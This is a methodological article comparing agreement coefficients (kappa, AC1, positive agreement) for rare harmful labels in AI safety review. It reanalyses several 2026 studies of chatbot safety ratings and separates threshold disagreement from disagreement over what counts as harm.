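### Human judgments with known answers

The best evidence for AC1 uses real raters. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had programmed the lengths, so they knew every right answer. They matched the judgments into 9,950 pairs and drew on these to build 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each. The sessions varied in difficulty (a gap of one to eight pixels between the two longest bars), number of categories (two to eight), and how evenly the items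 were distributed (50 to 50, 75 to 25 or 99 to 1).

Zhao and colleagues had set the bar lengths so that people would guess only between the two longest bars. Guessers should then agree on the wrong bar as often as they agree on the right one by luck. The researchers took chance agreement to be twice the number of wrong agreements, and subtracted it from percent agreement to get true reliability. They compared each coefficient with this standard using a directional r-squared, a squared correlation that keeps the sign of the original correlation.

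| | Directional r-squared with true reliability | Average error | Mean value at 99-to-1 skew (true reliability 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| S | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Pi and alpha performed almost exactly like kappa. The experiment supports Gwet on one important point, that people who are trying to answer correctly guess less than kappa's chance term implies. True chance agreement averaged 13% and reached only 38% in the hardest sessions, whereas kappa's formula put the average at 57%.

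Safety labeling differs from this task in several ways, including what raters expect. Zhao and colleagues told their raters nothing about the distribution, varied it at random from trial to trial, and created the 99-to-1 sessions by resampling afterwards, so the raters never had reason to expect one answer to be rare. A reviewer who has read hundreds of harmless conversations in a row does expect unsafe ones to be rare, and may start to miss them. Zhao and colleagues call for a follow-up study on raters' expectations.

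The rarer label was not very rare in the recorded data either. In the 99-to-1 sessions, pi's chance term averaged 0.68. With two labels, that corresponds to raters using the rarer label about 20% of the time, even though it was correct for only 1% of items, so most of those labels must have been mistakes. AC1 can take a wide range of values at a flag rate of 20%, so the experiment did not test it at rates of 2% or less, where that range is very narrow.

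Most importantly, the target was agreement over all items. Suppose one item in 100 is unsafe, and two raters are each right about 82% of the safe items and 82% of the unsafe ones. They agree on 70% of items, about as often as the people in the experiment did. Their AC1 is 0.58 and their kappa is 0.03. Each rater flags 19% of the items, but only 4% of those flags are correct. AC1 is therefore more informative about how often these raters agree, but kappa is a better guide to whether a researcher should act on a flag.

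The ranking also partly reflects the study's design. True reliability was percent agreement minus a correction that was usually small, which gave percent agreement an advantage in predicting it. Difficulty accounted for most of the variation between sessions, with true reliability falling from 0.82 in the easiest to 0.14 in the hardest, and any measure that follows overall agreement would track that decline. Zhao and colleagues attribute AC1's small average error mainly to mistaken assumptions that happened to cancel out. AC1's estimates of chance agreement explained less than 8% of the variation in actual chance agreement. In the sessions with only two categories, which most resemble safe-or-unsafe labels, AC1 averaged 0.47, compared with a true value of 0.54.

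### Why simulation studies disagree

Several research teams have ranked the coefficients by simulation, and their rankings follow largely from what each team chose as the right answer.

Tian and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, simulating 1,000 tables for each of 562,500 combinations of settings. Their simulated raters could be uncertain about the same items and make the same mistakes, which is more realistic than the independent raters of earlier simulations. AC1 had the smallest median bias, at −0.009, followed by an older measure called Yule's Y at −0.023 and S at −0.038. Kappa and its relatives had median biases between −0.07 and −0.08. However, they defined true agreement as independent of prevalence, so any coefficient that falls when harm is rare counts as biased. The lowest prevalence they tried was 10%.

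Tian and colleagues describe how Grant, Button and Snook judged coefficients by a different standard, which was how well they tracked d-prime. D-prime measures how well raters can tell whether a condition is present or absent. Grant, Button and Snook recommended Cohen's kappa and the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Their standard is closer to what a company needs from safety reviewers. Xu and Lorber used three qualitative criteria and preferred S, with AC1 second.

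Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, calculated the coefficients for all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with up to 68 items instead of simulating raters. They also ranked S, which they call G, first, with AC1 close behind, and criticized kappa. Most of these tables look nothing like safety labels, where nearly every item falls into the "both safe" cell. They ranked F1, calculated between two raters, among the worst measures because it ignores the items that both raters label safe. But researchers may want to leave those items out when harmful cases are rare.

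### The dispute with Krippendorff

These rankings reflect a disagreement about what reliability means. In 2013, Zhao, Liu and Deng critiqued 22 agreement coefficients and argued that the ones that correct for chance assume raters guess deliberately and as much as possible. Krippendorff, whose alpha was among them, published a dissent the same year. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), whose authors took part in the exchange, reports that Krippendorff separated reliability from agreement and acknowledged that alpha does not measure agreement. The paper interprets this as a concession that alpha is not a reliability index in the usual sense.

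The argument resumed when Feng wrote in 2015 that reliability is the degree of agreement between judges' ratings, and Krippendorff objected. In their reply, *Do not force agreement* (2016), Feng and Zhao called Krippendorff's position an arbitrary redefinition. These accounts come from Feng and Zhao's side of the dispute, and the concession looks less damaging from Krippendorff's. If reliability means how well labels separate the items of a population, as Kraemer held, alpha should be low when raters flag few of the same items.

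Researchers should name their main coefficient before they have data, as Menzner and Leidner advise, because AC1, S and the kappa family do not estimate the same quantity. Otherwise, a company whose reviewers share half of their flags can calculate all the coefficients and publish 0.98 instead of 0.49.

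## How often do raters agree about the harmful cases themselves?

Cicchetti and Feinstein, who described kappa's two paradoxes, proposed resolving them by reporting two figures instead of one. As Shankar and Bangdiwala explain, one measures agreement on the positive label and the other agreement on the negative label. For the two reviewers who share half of their flags, the figures are 0.50 for "unsafe" and 0.99 for "safe".

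### Positive and negative agreement

Positive agreement is the probability that a second rater flags an item, given that a randomly chosen rater flagged it. Negative agreement is the probability that the second rater passes an item that the first rater passed.

positive agreement = 2 × items both raters flagged / total flags from both raters

negative agreement = 2 × items both raters passed / total passes from both raters

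In the 1,000-output example, each reviewer flagged 20 outputs, which makes 40 flags. Both reviewers flagged the same ten outputs, so 20 of the 40 flags have a match and positive agreement is 0.50. The reviewers also made 1,960 passes, of which 1,940 have a match, so negative agreement is 0.99.

Percent agreement is an average of positive and negative agreement, weighted by the shares of "unsafe" and "safe" labels (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*). Here it is 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.98, so positive agreement has only one-fiftieth of the weight. If the reviewers had no flags in common, positive agreement would drop from 0.50 to 0, but percent agreement would drop only from 98% to 96%, and negative agreement from 0.99 to 0.98.

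Positive agreement is also the F1 score of one rater against the other, and the score is the same whichever rater's labels are treated as correct.

Some researchers use the Jaccard coefficient (J), which is the number of items both raters flagged divided by the number at least one of them flagged. For the two reviewers, it is 10/30, or 0.33. Positive agreement equals 2J / (1 + J), so the two measures contain the same information. But J is lower unless agreement is perfect or absent, so readers comparing studies need to know which measure each study used.

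With more than two raters, a researcher can take each flag in turn, find the share of the other raters who flagged the same item, and average these shares over all flags. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians read 20 fetal heart traces. One called 60% of the traces abnormal, while the others called between 30% and 45% abnormal. Positive agreement was 0.66 for all five and 0.83 without the one who called 60% abnormal.

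In *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002), Gwet answered Cicchetti and Feinstein by arguing that a chance-corrected coefficient gives a broad picture and cannot answer every specific question about a study. Researchers interested in agreement on one label could restrict a statistic to that label. This is a fair defense of summary measures, but people looking for rare harm usually most need to know how well raters agree on the harmful cases.

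### Why kappa and AC1 give different answers

Suppose again that two raters have the same flag rate p and disagree on a share d of the items. Half of the disagreements are items that only Rater A flagged, so both raters flag a share p − d/2. Dividing this by p gives a positive agreement of 1 − d/(2p). The other measures also equal 1 minus the disagreement divided by some quantity:

| Measure | Formula | Divisor when p is 2% | Value when d is also 2% |
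|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 1 − d | 1 | 0.980 |
| AC1 | 1 − d / (1 − 2p(1 − p)) | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| Kappa | 1 − d / (2p(1 − p)) | 0.039 | 0.490 |
| Positive agreement | 1 − d / (2p) | 0.040 | 0.500 |

As flags become rarer, 1 − p approaches 1, so kappa's divisor gets close to that of positive agreement. AC1's divisor also approaches 1, which is the divisor of percent agreement. The coefficients therefore conflict when harm is rare, because kappa then measures agreement on the unsafe cases while AC1 measures agreement on all cases.

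The formulas for kappa and positive agreement combine into

positive agreement = 1 − (1 − kappa)(1 − p)

The two therefore differ by less than the flag rate when kappa is positive. The relation is exact for Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa, even if raters flag at different rates, as long as p is their average rate. For Cohen's kappa, it is a close approximation when flags are rare.

The next table shows the convergence. In every row, both raters flag the same 10 outputs, and each flags another 10 that the other passes. Only the number of outputs that both raters pass changes.

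| Outputs both raters pass | Total outputs | Percent agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 100 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 970 | 1,000 | 98% | 0.979 | 0.490 | 0.50 |
| 9,970 | 10,000 | 99.8% | 0.998 | 0.499 | 0.50 |

A company could therefore raise AC1 from 0.71 to 0.998 by adding obviously harmless outputs to the test, without its raters agreeing on any more unsafe ones. The same additions raise kappa, but not above 0.50 while the raters share only half of their flags.

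In a 2005 paper on information retrieval, George Hripcsak and Adam Rothschild reported that kappa approaches F1 as the number of shared negatives grows. The blog post *F-measure* (2025) describes this result and sets out to demonstrate it numerically. Sometimes the shared negatives can't be counted. If two people mark harmful passages in a long transcript, for example, there is no definite number of passages that both left unmarked, because each person might divide the text differently. Percent agreement, kappa and AC1 all need that number, but positive agreement does not. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* arrives at the formula for positive agreement in tasks where raters can report any number of findings. When there are very many negatives, kappa becomes the share of findings that the other rater confirmed.

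### DistressBench

The limiting result can be used to check a recent argument for AC1. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how well chatbots support people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The benchmark, built at the data company Scale AI, has 718 conversations with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counselors. Each conversation has a list of criteria, such as giving the number of a crisis line. To check the automated scoring, three licensed clinicians judged four chatbots' replies to 75 of the conversations, each marking 2,908 criteria as met or not met.

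The criteria fall into seven dimensions, and the rarer label is "met" in some and "not met" in others. Few replies contained a disclaimer that the chatbot is not a clinician, so "met" is the rarer label there. Most replies avoided harmful suggestions, so "not met" is the rarer label on that dimension and the closest equivalent here to an "unsafe" flag. The last column of the table below, which Rein and colleagues do not report, comes from applying the formula above to their kappa and base rate for each dimension.

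| Dimension | Rarer label | Its share | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on the rarer label (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable resources | Not met | 36% | 89.5% | 0.771 | 0.806 | 0.85 |
| De-escalation | Met | 45% | 80.9% | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.79 |
| Compassionate engagement | Not met | 25% | 79.7% | 0.457 | 0.675 | 0.59 |
| Identification of distress | Not met | 25% | 75.1% | 0.332 | 0.604 | 0.50 |
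| Harmless response | Not met | 15% | 84.4% | 0.387 | 0.791 | 0.48 |
| Disclaimers | Met | 5% | 92.8% | 0.274 | 0.920 | 0.31 |
| Avoiding moralization | Not met | 10% | 85.9% | 0.206 | 0.828 | 0.29 |

Rein and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading for disclaimers and moralization. Kappa makes it look as if the clinicians barely agreed, even though percent agreement on disclaimers was the highest of all seven dimensions. They conclude that AC1 is "the more faithful summary" where one label is rare.

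A kappa of 0.274 doesn't mean the clinicians were guessing. When one clinician found a disclaimer, another found it 31% of the time, about six times the rate expected by chance. But 31% is still low, and you can't tell that from an AC1 of 0.920, because two people who each marked a random 5% of the criteria as met would agree on about 90% of all the criteria and have an AC1 of about 0.89.

AC1 summarizes overall agreement well, but not agreement on the rarer label. On the harmless-response dimension, AC1 was 0.791, but when one clinician judged that a reply failed, another agreed only 48% of the time.

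This makes some of the benchmark's findings less certain. Rein and colleagues report that the median chatbot met 94.5% of the criteria for harmless responses, and they consider this dimension saturated. With so few failures, comparing chatbots depends on recognizing the ones that remain, and the clinicians often disagreed about failures. The best chatbot met 84.6% of the disclaimer criteria, compared with a median of 8.3%, but it was not among the four whose replies the clinicians judged, so they saw few disclaimers. The gap is probably too large for labeling errors to explain, and clinicians might agree more readily about a chatbot that gives clear disclaimers, but the calibration data cannot confirm this.

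The figure of 0.31 is uncertain. The clinicians judged 300 replies, and if most had a single disclaimer criterion, each clinician marked only about 15 criteria as met.

AC1 also made a large difference in agreement look small. Rein and colleagues compared the clinicians with the majority vote of three language models. On disclaimers, AC1 was 0.920 between clinicians and 0.951 between a clinician and the models' vote, while kappa doubled from 0.274 to 0.554. By the same calculation as before, agreement on the disclaimers that were present was 0.31 between clinicians and about 0.58 between a clinician and the models' vote.

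The choice of coefficient also changes which dimension looks weakest. Rein and colleagues single out identification of distress, which had the lowest percent agreement and the lowest AC1. The clinicians agreed no less often when the user's distress was implicit (79.3%) than when it was explicit (74.0%). Agreement was also no higher when the criterion quoted the user's words. They concluded that the cause was the instructions, which did not specify whether a reply must state that it recognizes the distress or may show this by acting on it. This ambiguity is a fault whichever coefficient is used.

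They also suggest that clinicians agree most when they only have to check whether a reply contains specific content, such as crisis resources or disclaimers. Agreement on the rarer label supports this for crisis resources, where it is 0.85, but not for disclaimers, where percent agreement is high mainly because almost no reply contained one.

### Pooling several kinds of harm

Across all 2,908 criteria, the clinicians' kappa was 0.640, higher than in six of the seven dimensions. The average kappa for the seven dimensions was 0.434. Pooling raises kappa because the clinicians all know that disclaimers are usually absent and that chatbots seldom moralize, so they can agree on many criteria just by knowing the dimension, without agreeing on which replies are the exceptions.

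Safety forms that cover many kinds of harm have the same problem. If one category is common and another is very rare, two raters who know this will have a respectable pooled kappa even if they never flag the same item in the rare category. Rein and colleagues report both pooled and per-category figures and attribute most of the difference to skewed base rates. A researcher studying a particular kind of harm needs the figure for that category.

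### The ratings that Rein and colleagues withdrew

Rein and colleagues had also planned to measure how a chatbot's safety changes during a conversation. They asked the same clinicians to rate 492 individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and to say whether they would send each one. Kappa was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for sending, and they dropped the analysis. They did not publish how often clinicians used each label, so readers cannot tell directly whether kappa was low because some labels were rare.

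For the question about sending, knowing that one clinician would refuse to send a reply raises the chance that another would also refuse by at most five percentage points, however often clinicians refuse. If clinicians would refuse to send a share p of the replies, the formula puts the chance of a second refusal, given a first, at p + 0.05(1 − p). This is 52.5% if clinicians refuse half of the replies and about 10% if they refuse 5%.

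The missing refusal rate matters much more for percent agreement and AC1. With a kappa of 0.05, percent agreement would be about 53% and AC1 0.05 if clinicians refused half of the replies, 91% and 0.90 if they refused 5%, and 98% and 0.98 if they refused 1%. If refusals were rare, the argument that Rein and colleagues make for the disclaimer labels would also have justified keeping these ratings. But they were right to withdraw the ratings whatever the rate, because one clinician's decision barely predicts another's.

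We can conclude less about the unsafe replies from the three-level safety rating. Its kappa of 0.03 is a weighted average over the three levels, and a rare level has little weight, so clinicians could have agreed somewhat better about the unsafe replies than they did overall.

### Two other datasets from 2026

Researchers who publish several coefficients often emphasize the highest. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find and summarize 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI. Two researchers then checked 100 of the summaries for accuracy and completeness. They agreed about completeness for 93% of the summaries, with a kappa of 0.190 and an AC1 of 0.923. Rowe and colleagues describe kappa as heavily deflated and cite AC1 and percent agreement as evidence of "consistently strong reliability".

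Because there were only 100 summaries, the published figures are enough to reconstruct the table of labels. One researcher judged three summaries incomplete and the other judged six, with only one in common. Positive agreement on "incomplete" is therefore 2/9, or 0.22. For accuracy, one researcher found five faulty summaries and the other found seven, with two in common, which gives 0.33. The researchers discussed their disagreements and settled on a final label for each summary, so the published error rates do not depend on either person's judgment alone. But the low agreement shows that one person working alone would have been unreliable at detecting faulty summaries.

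The same two researchers did much better at deciding whether a post described harm from AI. The sample for this check contained many such posts. The published figures imply that each researcher identified 36 out of 100, and that 31 of these were the same posts. Positive agreement was 0.86 and kappa was 0.783. AC1 was 0.815, lower than the 0.923 for completeness, even though the researchers had agreed on only one incomplete summary in that check.

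Some other checks in the study were even less informative. Two researchers judged whether the language model had correctly identified the author's objective in 12 posts. They agreed on nine, with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.680. These figures imply that one researcher accepted all 12 of the model's labels, while the other rejected three. We can't tell from these judgments alone whether the first researcher checked the labels before accepting them.

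*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 social media posts by people protesting OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. Two coders marked each post for ten themes, such as treating the model as a companion. Lai reports a mean AC1 of 0.93 in the main text and calls agreement high. An appendix gives a mean kappa of about 0.51. It also lists positive agreement for every theme, which few papers do, and the mean of those ten values is 0.54.

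Lai's appendix confirms the limiting result on real labels. F1 and positive agreement are identical for all ten themes. For a theme that the coders found in about 3% of posts, kappa was 0.67 and positive agreement was 0.68. The gap was wider for a theme that they found in a third of posts, where kappa was 0.81 and positive agreement was 0.87.

The next table compares labels from the three datasets. Except for Lai's themes, the values in the last column are calculated from the published figures.

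| Dataset | Rarer label | Its share | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues | Reply contains a disclaimer | 5% | 92.8% | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Rowe and colleagues | Summary is incomplete | 5% | 93.0% | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Lai | AI replaces human contact | 5% | 93.6% | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Lai | AI relieves loneliness | 8% | 97.5% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

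Lai's theme about loneliness shows that a rare label need not have a low kappa. The coders found it in only 8% of posts, but mostly in the same ones. Its positive agreement was more than twice that of the theme about replacing human contact, but its AC1 was only 0.04 higher. Lai argues that kappa is deflated for extremely rare themes and that AC1 reflects their reliability better. The rarest theme, relying on AI for decisions, is a poor example of this, because its AC1 rounds to 1.00 even though one coder found it in a single post and the other never found it.

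### Limits of positive agreement

Positive agreement is not corrected for chance. Two raters who flag items at random at the same rate p will have a positive agreement of p, so a score of 0.50 equals the chance level if they flag half of the items but is 25 times the chance level if they flag 2%. Silveira and Siqueira treat 0.5 as the neutral point and propose rescaling F1 so that 0.5 becomes zero. This would give the two reviewers a score of zero, although they share far more flags than chance would produce.

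A better correction subtracts the positive agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that the raters could have gained:

(positive agreement − p) / (1 − p)

When two raters flag cases at the same rate, positive agreement corrected for chance equals kappa. For the two reviewers, it is (0.50 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.49. When flags are rare, the correction is so small that positive agreement and kappa are nearly interchangeable, and positive agreement is easier to explain to someone who has to act on the labels.

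It also means that positive agreement, like kappa, depends on prevalence. For the earlier pair of raters, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, positive agreement is 0.78 when half of the outputs are unsafe, 0.66 when 10% are, 0.24 when 1% are and 0.05 when 0.1% are. Both measures therefore compare two teams fairly only if the teams rated similar material.

Nor does positive agreement reveal harm that both raters missed, because the formula counts only items that at least one of them flagged.

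When there are few flags, a single label can change the result a lot. Lai's two coders agreed that one post contained the theme of AI improving people's social lives, and they disagreed about three others, so positive agreement was 0.40. It would have been 0 if one coder had missed the shared post, and 0.67 if they had agreed that one of the disputed posts fit the theme. Researchers should therefore publish the number of flags and a confidence interval with the result.

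Positive agreement can be low because one rater flags more items than the other or because the two flag different items, and the score alone does not show which. For Lai's theme about AI replacing human contact, one coder marked 27 posts and the other marked 114, including 23 of the first coder's posts and 91 others. With totals this different, positive agreement would have been only 0.38 even if the second coder's posts had included all 27 of the first coder's. It was 0.33. The second coder may have understood the theme the same way but applied it less strictly, or may have understood it more broadly.

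## How can a difference in strictness be told from a difference over what counts as harm?

Raters who would rank outputs in the same order from mildest to worst may still disagree because they draw the line for "unsafe" at different points. This is threshold disagreement, or a difference in strictness. In construct disagreement, raters would rank the outputs differently because they have different ideas of what makes an output unsafe. Asking one rater to flag more readily can fix threshold disagreement, but it won't help if one rater counts bad medical advice as harmful and the other counts only violence.

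"Strict" can have opposite meanings here, since a rater who is strict about safety flags many outputs, while one who is strict about the definition of harm flags few. "Threshold" is a clearer term, because a rater with a high threshold flags only severe outputs, and therefore few.

In each column below, two raters label 1,000 outputs.

| | Nested flags | Crossing flags |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters: unsafe | 10 | 10 |
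| Only Rater A: unsafe | 0 | 15 |
| Only Rater B: unsafe | 30 | 15 |
| Both raters: safe | 960 | 960 |
| Flag rates of A and B | 1% and 4% | 2.5% and 2.5% |
| Percent agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Positive agreement | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AC1 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Kappa | 0.390 | 0.385 |

The coefficients are nearly the same for both pairs. Kappa is slightly higher for the nested pair only because its two raters flag at different rates, which is the second kappa paradox. But a difference in strictness alone could produce only the nested flags, because if the crossing raters ranked the outputs identically and each flagged the worst 25, they would flag the same 25.

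### Splitting disagreement into two parts

The outputs on which two raters disagree are those that only A flagged and those that only B flagged. Shared flags count equally towards both raters' totals, so the difference between the totals equals the difference between these two groups. The rest of the disagreement is twice the smaller group. In shares of all outputs,

total disagreement = difference in flag rates + 2 × smaller one-sided disagreement

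The difference in flag rates is the least disagreement that raters with those rates can have. The rest comes from swaps, in which A flags one output and B flags a different one instead. The nested pair disagrees on 3% of outputs, all because of the difference in flag rates (3% = 3% + 0). The crossing pair also disagrees on 3%, but all of it comes from swaps, each of which adds two disagreements (3% = 0 + 2 × 1.5%).

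Geographers make a similar distinction when they compare maps. A map can show the wrong amount of forest, or the right amount in the wrong places. In *Death to Kappa*, Pontius and Millones (2011) call these quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement, and recommend reporting them instead of kappa.

The split helps explain the coders' disagreement over Lai's theme about AI replacing human contact, which one coder marked far more often than the other. The difference between their totals accounts for 87 of the 95 posts they disagreed on, and the other 8 are swaps. The coder who marked fewer posts therefore seems to have had a higher threshold.

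Nested flags can also come from a broader idea of harm. Suppose the nested pair's ten shared flags are all for violent threats, and B's 30 extra flags are all for bad medical advice. If A doesn't regard bad advice as a safety matter, lowering A's threshold would produce more flags for mild threats and none for the advice. The table would look the same whether B is stricter or has a broader idea of harm, so someone has to read the 30 outputs to tell which.

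Swaps are equally ambiguous, because raters with the same idea of harm also make careless mistakes in both directions. A researcher can distinguish carelessness from different ideas of harm by having raters label some of the same outputs again after a delay. Careless raters will often contradict their own earlier labels, whereas raters with different ideas of harm should mostly repeat them.

### Kappa divided by its maximum

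Some researchers divide kappa by the highest value it could take given the raters' flag rates. Raters with different rates have to disagree on at least the difference, so

maximum kappa = (1 − difference in flag rates − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The maximum kappa is 0.39 for the nested pair and 1 for the crossing pair. Dividing kappa by its maximum gives 1.00 for the nested pair and 0.385 for the crossing pair, so this ratio does distinguish them. It equals the share of the less frequent flagger's flags that the other rater also made, corrected for chance. For Lai's two coders, kappa is 0.31 and the ratio is 0.84.

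Critics object that the ratio leaves out differences in strictness, which they consider a real fault. The nested raters score 1.00, but B flags four times as many outputs as A, so whether a company blocks an output may depend on who reads it. The ratio also keeps kappa's comparison with random labeling, which Pontius and Millones reject as a baseline.

When flags are rare, the ratio can depend on very few labels. If Rater A flagged only one output and B's 40 flags included it, the ratio would be 1.00, although kappa would be only 0.05. If B had not flagged that output, the ratio would be −0.04. The ratio is useful for describing how far one rater's flags fall within the other's, but only when reported with both flag rates and the number of flags.

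### Nested decisions with different rankings

A study of AI raters gives a clear example of how nested flags can mislead people who look only at the split. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, built 880 raters from 11 language models by varying the instructions, the answer format and the scoring. Each rater read 189 interviews and estimated each participant's score on a 0-to-24 depression questionnaire, where 10 or more counted as a positive screen.

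Lin concentrated on the 540 raters that ranked participants reasonably well, meaning that at least 70% of the time they scored a participant who had screened positive on the questionnaire higher than one who had not. Two of these raters drawn at random still disagreed on 40% of participants. Unequal flag rates accounted for 38 percentage points of this disagreement, and swaps for 2.3. Raters with low thresholds flagged almost everyone that raters with high thresholds flagged, and others as well.

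Two models ranked people almost equally well but had very different thresholds. Per 100 people, of whom 30 had screened positive, one model would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while the other would flag 80 and miss one.

The raters differed in how they ranked participants by depression, as well as in where they drew the line. Lin tested this by having each rater flag the same number of participants, its highest-scoring 30% or so, which removed differences in strictness. Among the reasonably accurate raters that gave finely graded scores, two raters still made different decisions about 18% of participants, and 30% of the people one selected were missing from the other's list. Random selection would have produced disagreement on about 42%, so the rankings had much in common but were far from identical.

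The original split did not show this because widely different flag rates leave little room for swaps. Suppose two raters flag 20% and 80% of participants at random, so they share no ranking. They will disagree on 68% of participants, and the difference in their flag rates will account for 60 of those 68 points, leaving a remainder of only 8. A small remainder is therefore weak evidence of a common ranking unless the flag rates are close.

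Lin also had raters select only the top tenth of participants. Overall disagreement fell to 9%, but 46% of the participants one rater selected were now not selected by another. As with rare unsafe outputs, overall disagreement fell even though the raters' selections overlapped less.

Some changes that seemed to affect only the threshold also altered the ranking. Telling the models to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent changed 21% of decisions at the fixed cut-off and 14% when the number selected was held constant. Reversing the answer letters, which had no clinical meaning, changed 20% at the fixed cut-off and 21% when the number selected was held constant.

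Resetting the raters' cut-offs reduced their disagreement but did not eliminate it. Lin used the questionnaire scores of 40 participants to move each rater's cut-off so that the rater flagged about the right share of people. Among the remaining participants, accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. Disagreement stayed near 20% when Lin used 80 participants instead.

These analyses were exploratory, and Lin had no clinicians rate the same interviews. The AI raters flagged anywhere from none to all of the participants, and trained people would probably vary less. The 38 points are therefore not an estimate of how much of the disagreement between human safety raters comes from thresholds. The equal-numbers test would also work for human raters if they gave graded scores.

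### Severity, noise and thresholds

Statisticians can describe both kinds of disagreement with a model in which every output has a true severity. A rater perceives this severity with random error and flags the output if the perceived severity exceeds the rater's own threshold. The probability of a flag rises with true severity and is one half when true severity equals the threshold.

The model comes from signal detection theory, which treats how well someone distinguishes signal from noise separately from how readily they report a signal. *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* (Uebersax, 1987) applied the theory to agreement between diagnosticians. *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989) gives methods for estimating accuracy from agreement when ratings depend on a continuous trait of this kind.

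How often raters should be expected to agree depends on whether unsafe outputs vary in severity. Suppose each of two raters has a 70% chance of flagging any unsafe output. If their errors are independent, both will flag 49% of the unsafe outputs. Now suppose half of the unsafe outputs are subtle, and each rater has a 50% chance of flagging them, while the other half are blatant, and the chance is 90%. Each rater still flags 70% overall, but both flag 53%, because they tend to miss the same subtle cases. Uebersax used this example to criticize analyses that treat every positive case as equally easy to detect, as Kraemer's formula for kappa does.

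The tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely two raters' perceived severities match, using only their yes-or-no labels. It assumes the perceived severities follow a normal distribution. For the nested pair, the estimate is 1, so the labels fit two raters who perceive the same severities but set different thresholds, 2.33 and 1.75 standard deviations above the average output. For the crossing pair, the estimate is about 0.77, and both thresholds are at 1.96.

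A correlation of 0.77 has at least two explanations. The crossing raters may agree completely about what harm is, with noise making up 23% of the variation in each rater's perceptions. Or each may be perfectly consistent, but with a somewhat different idea of harm. The correlation also depends on very few labels. In the nested case, if one of Rater A's ten flags had fallen outside Rater B's 40, the estimate would have dropped from 1 to about 0.90.

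Not everyone accepts that a continuous severity lies behind yes-or-no labels. In 1912 the statistician Udny Yule objected that "all those who have died of smallpox are equally dead", as Muthen and Hofacker (1988) recount in *Testing the Assumptions Underlying Tetrachoric Correlations*. The same objection applies to some safety rules. A reply either reveals a particular person's home address or it doesn't, and placing such replies on a scale of severity may add nothing. Muthen and Hofacker thought researchers should settle the question by testing the model against data.

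### Why two raters are not enough

Two raters who give yes-or-no labels cannot test the severity model. Their table has four cells whose shares sum to 100%, so it contains three independent numbers. The model also has three adjustable numbers, a threshold for each rater and the correlation between them. It can fit any such table perfectly, including one produced by raters to whom it does not apply. More raters supply more information than the model needs to fit itself to the data:

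| Raters labeling every output | Independent shares in the data | Thresholds and correlations | Left over for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 31 | 15 | 16 |

Muthen and Hofacker ran the three-way test on survey questions, which correspond to raters here. They used 3,921 people's answers about whether abortion should be legal in six situations. Of the 20 possible sets of three questions, four failed the test, and all four included the question about rape. They found no evidence against the model among the other five questions. A company could use the same method to find a rater who appears in every set that fails.

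Three raters are enough to test the assumption about the distribution of severity, but they reveal little about whether the labels reflect a single idea of harm. A single shared severity can always explain the three correlations between raters if all are positive and none is too small relative to the others. Four raters give six correlations, and a model with a single severity has only four adjustable numbers to match them, one for each rater's link to severity. Construct disagreement can then show up as a poor fit, for example when the raters form two pairs that agree closely within each pair but only weakly across pairs.

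Uebersax suggested a simpler check that counts how many raters flag each case. In a hypothetical example with ten diagnosticians and 100 patients, Uebersax compared these counts with those expected from five curves relating severity to the chance of a diagnosis. One curve fitted much better than the rest. Because this check assumes all raters have the same curve, it cannot identify individuals with unusual thresholds.

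Rarity weakens all of these tests. If three raters each flag 2% of 1,000 outputs, at most 60 outputs have any flags, and these are divided among seven of the eight cells in the three-way table.

Graded scores give more information per output. In *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), a project on checking AI answers to veterinary questions, experts rated how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet relied on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). With scores like these, a researcher could lower the nested Rater A's cut-off until A flags 40 outputs, then check whether the 30 new ones are the same 30 that only B had flagged before. If they are, the raters differed only in their thresholds.

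Items with known answers can separate thresholds from ability even with one rater. The usual measure is d-prime:

d-prime = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose one rater flags 50% of the known unsafe items and 1% of the safe ones, while another flags 84% and 9%. The second rater catches more harm and raises nine times as many false alarms, but both have a d-prime of 2.3, so they differ only in threshold. A third rater who flags 50% of the unsafe items and 9% of the safe ones has a d-prime of 1.3, and changing that rater's threshold would not raise it to 2.3.

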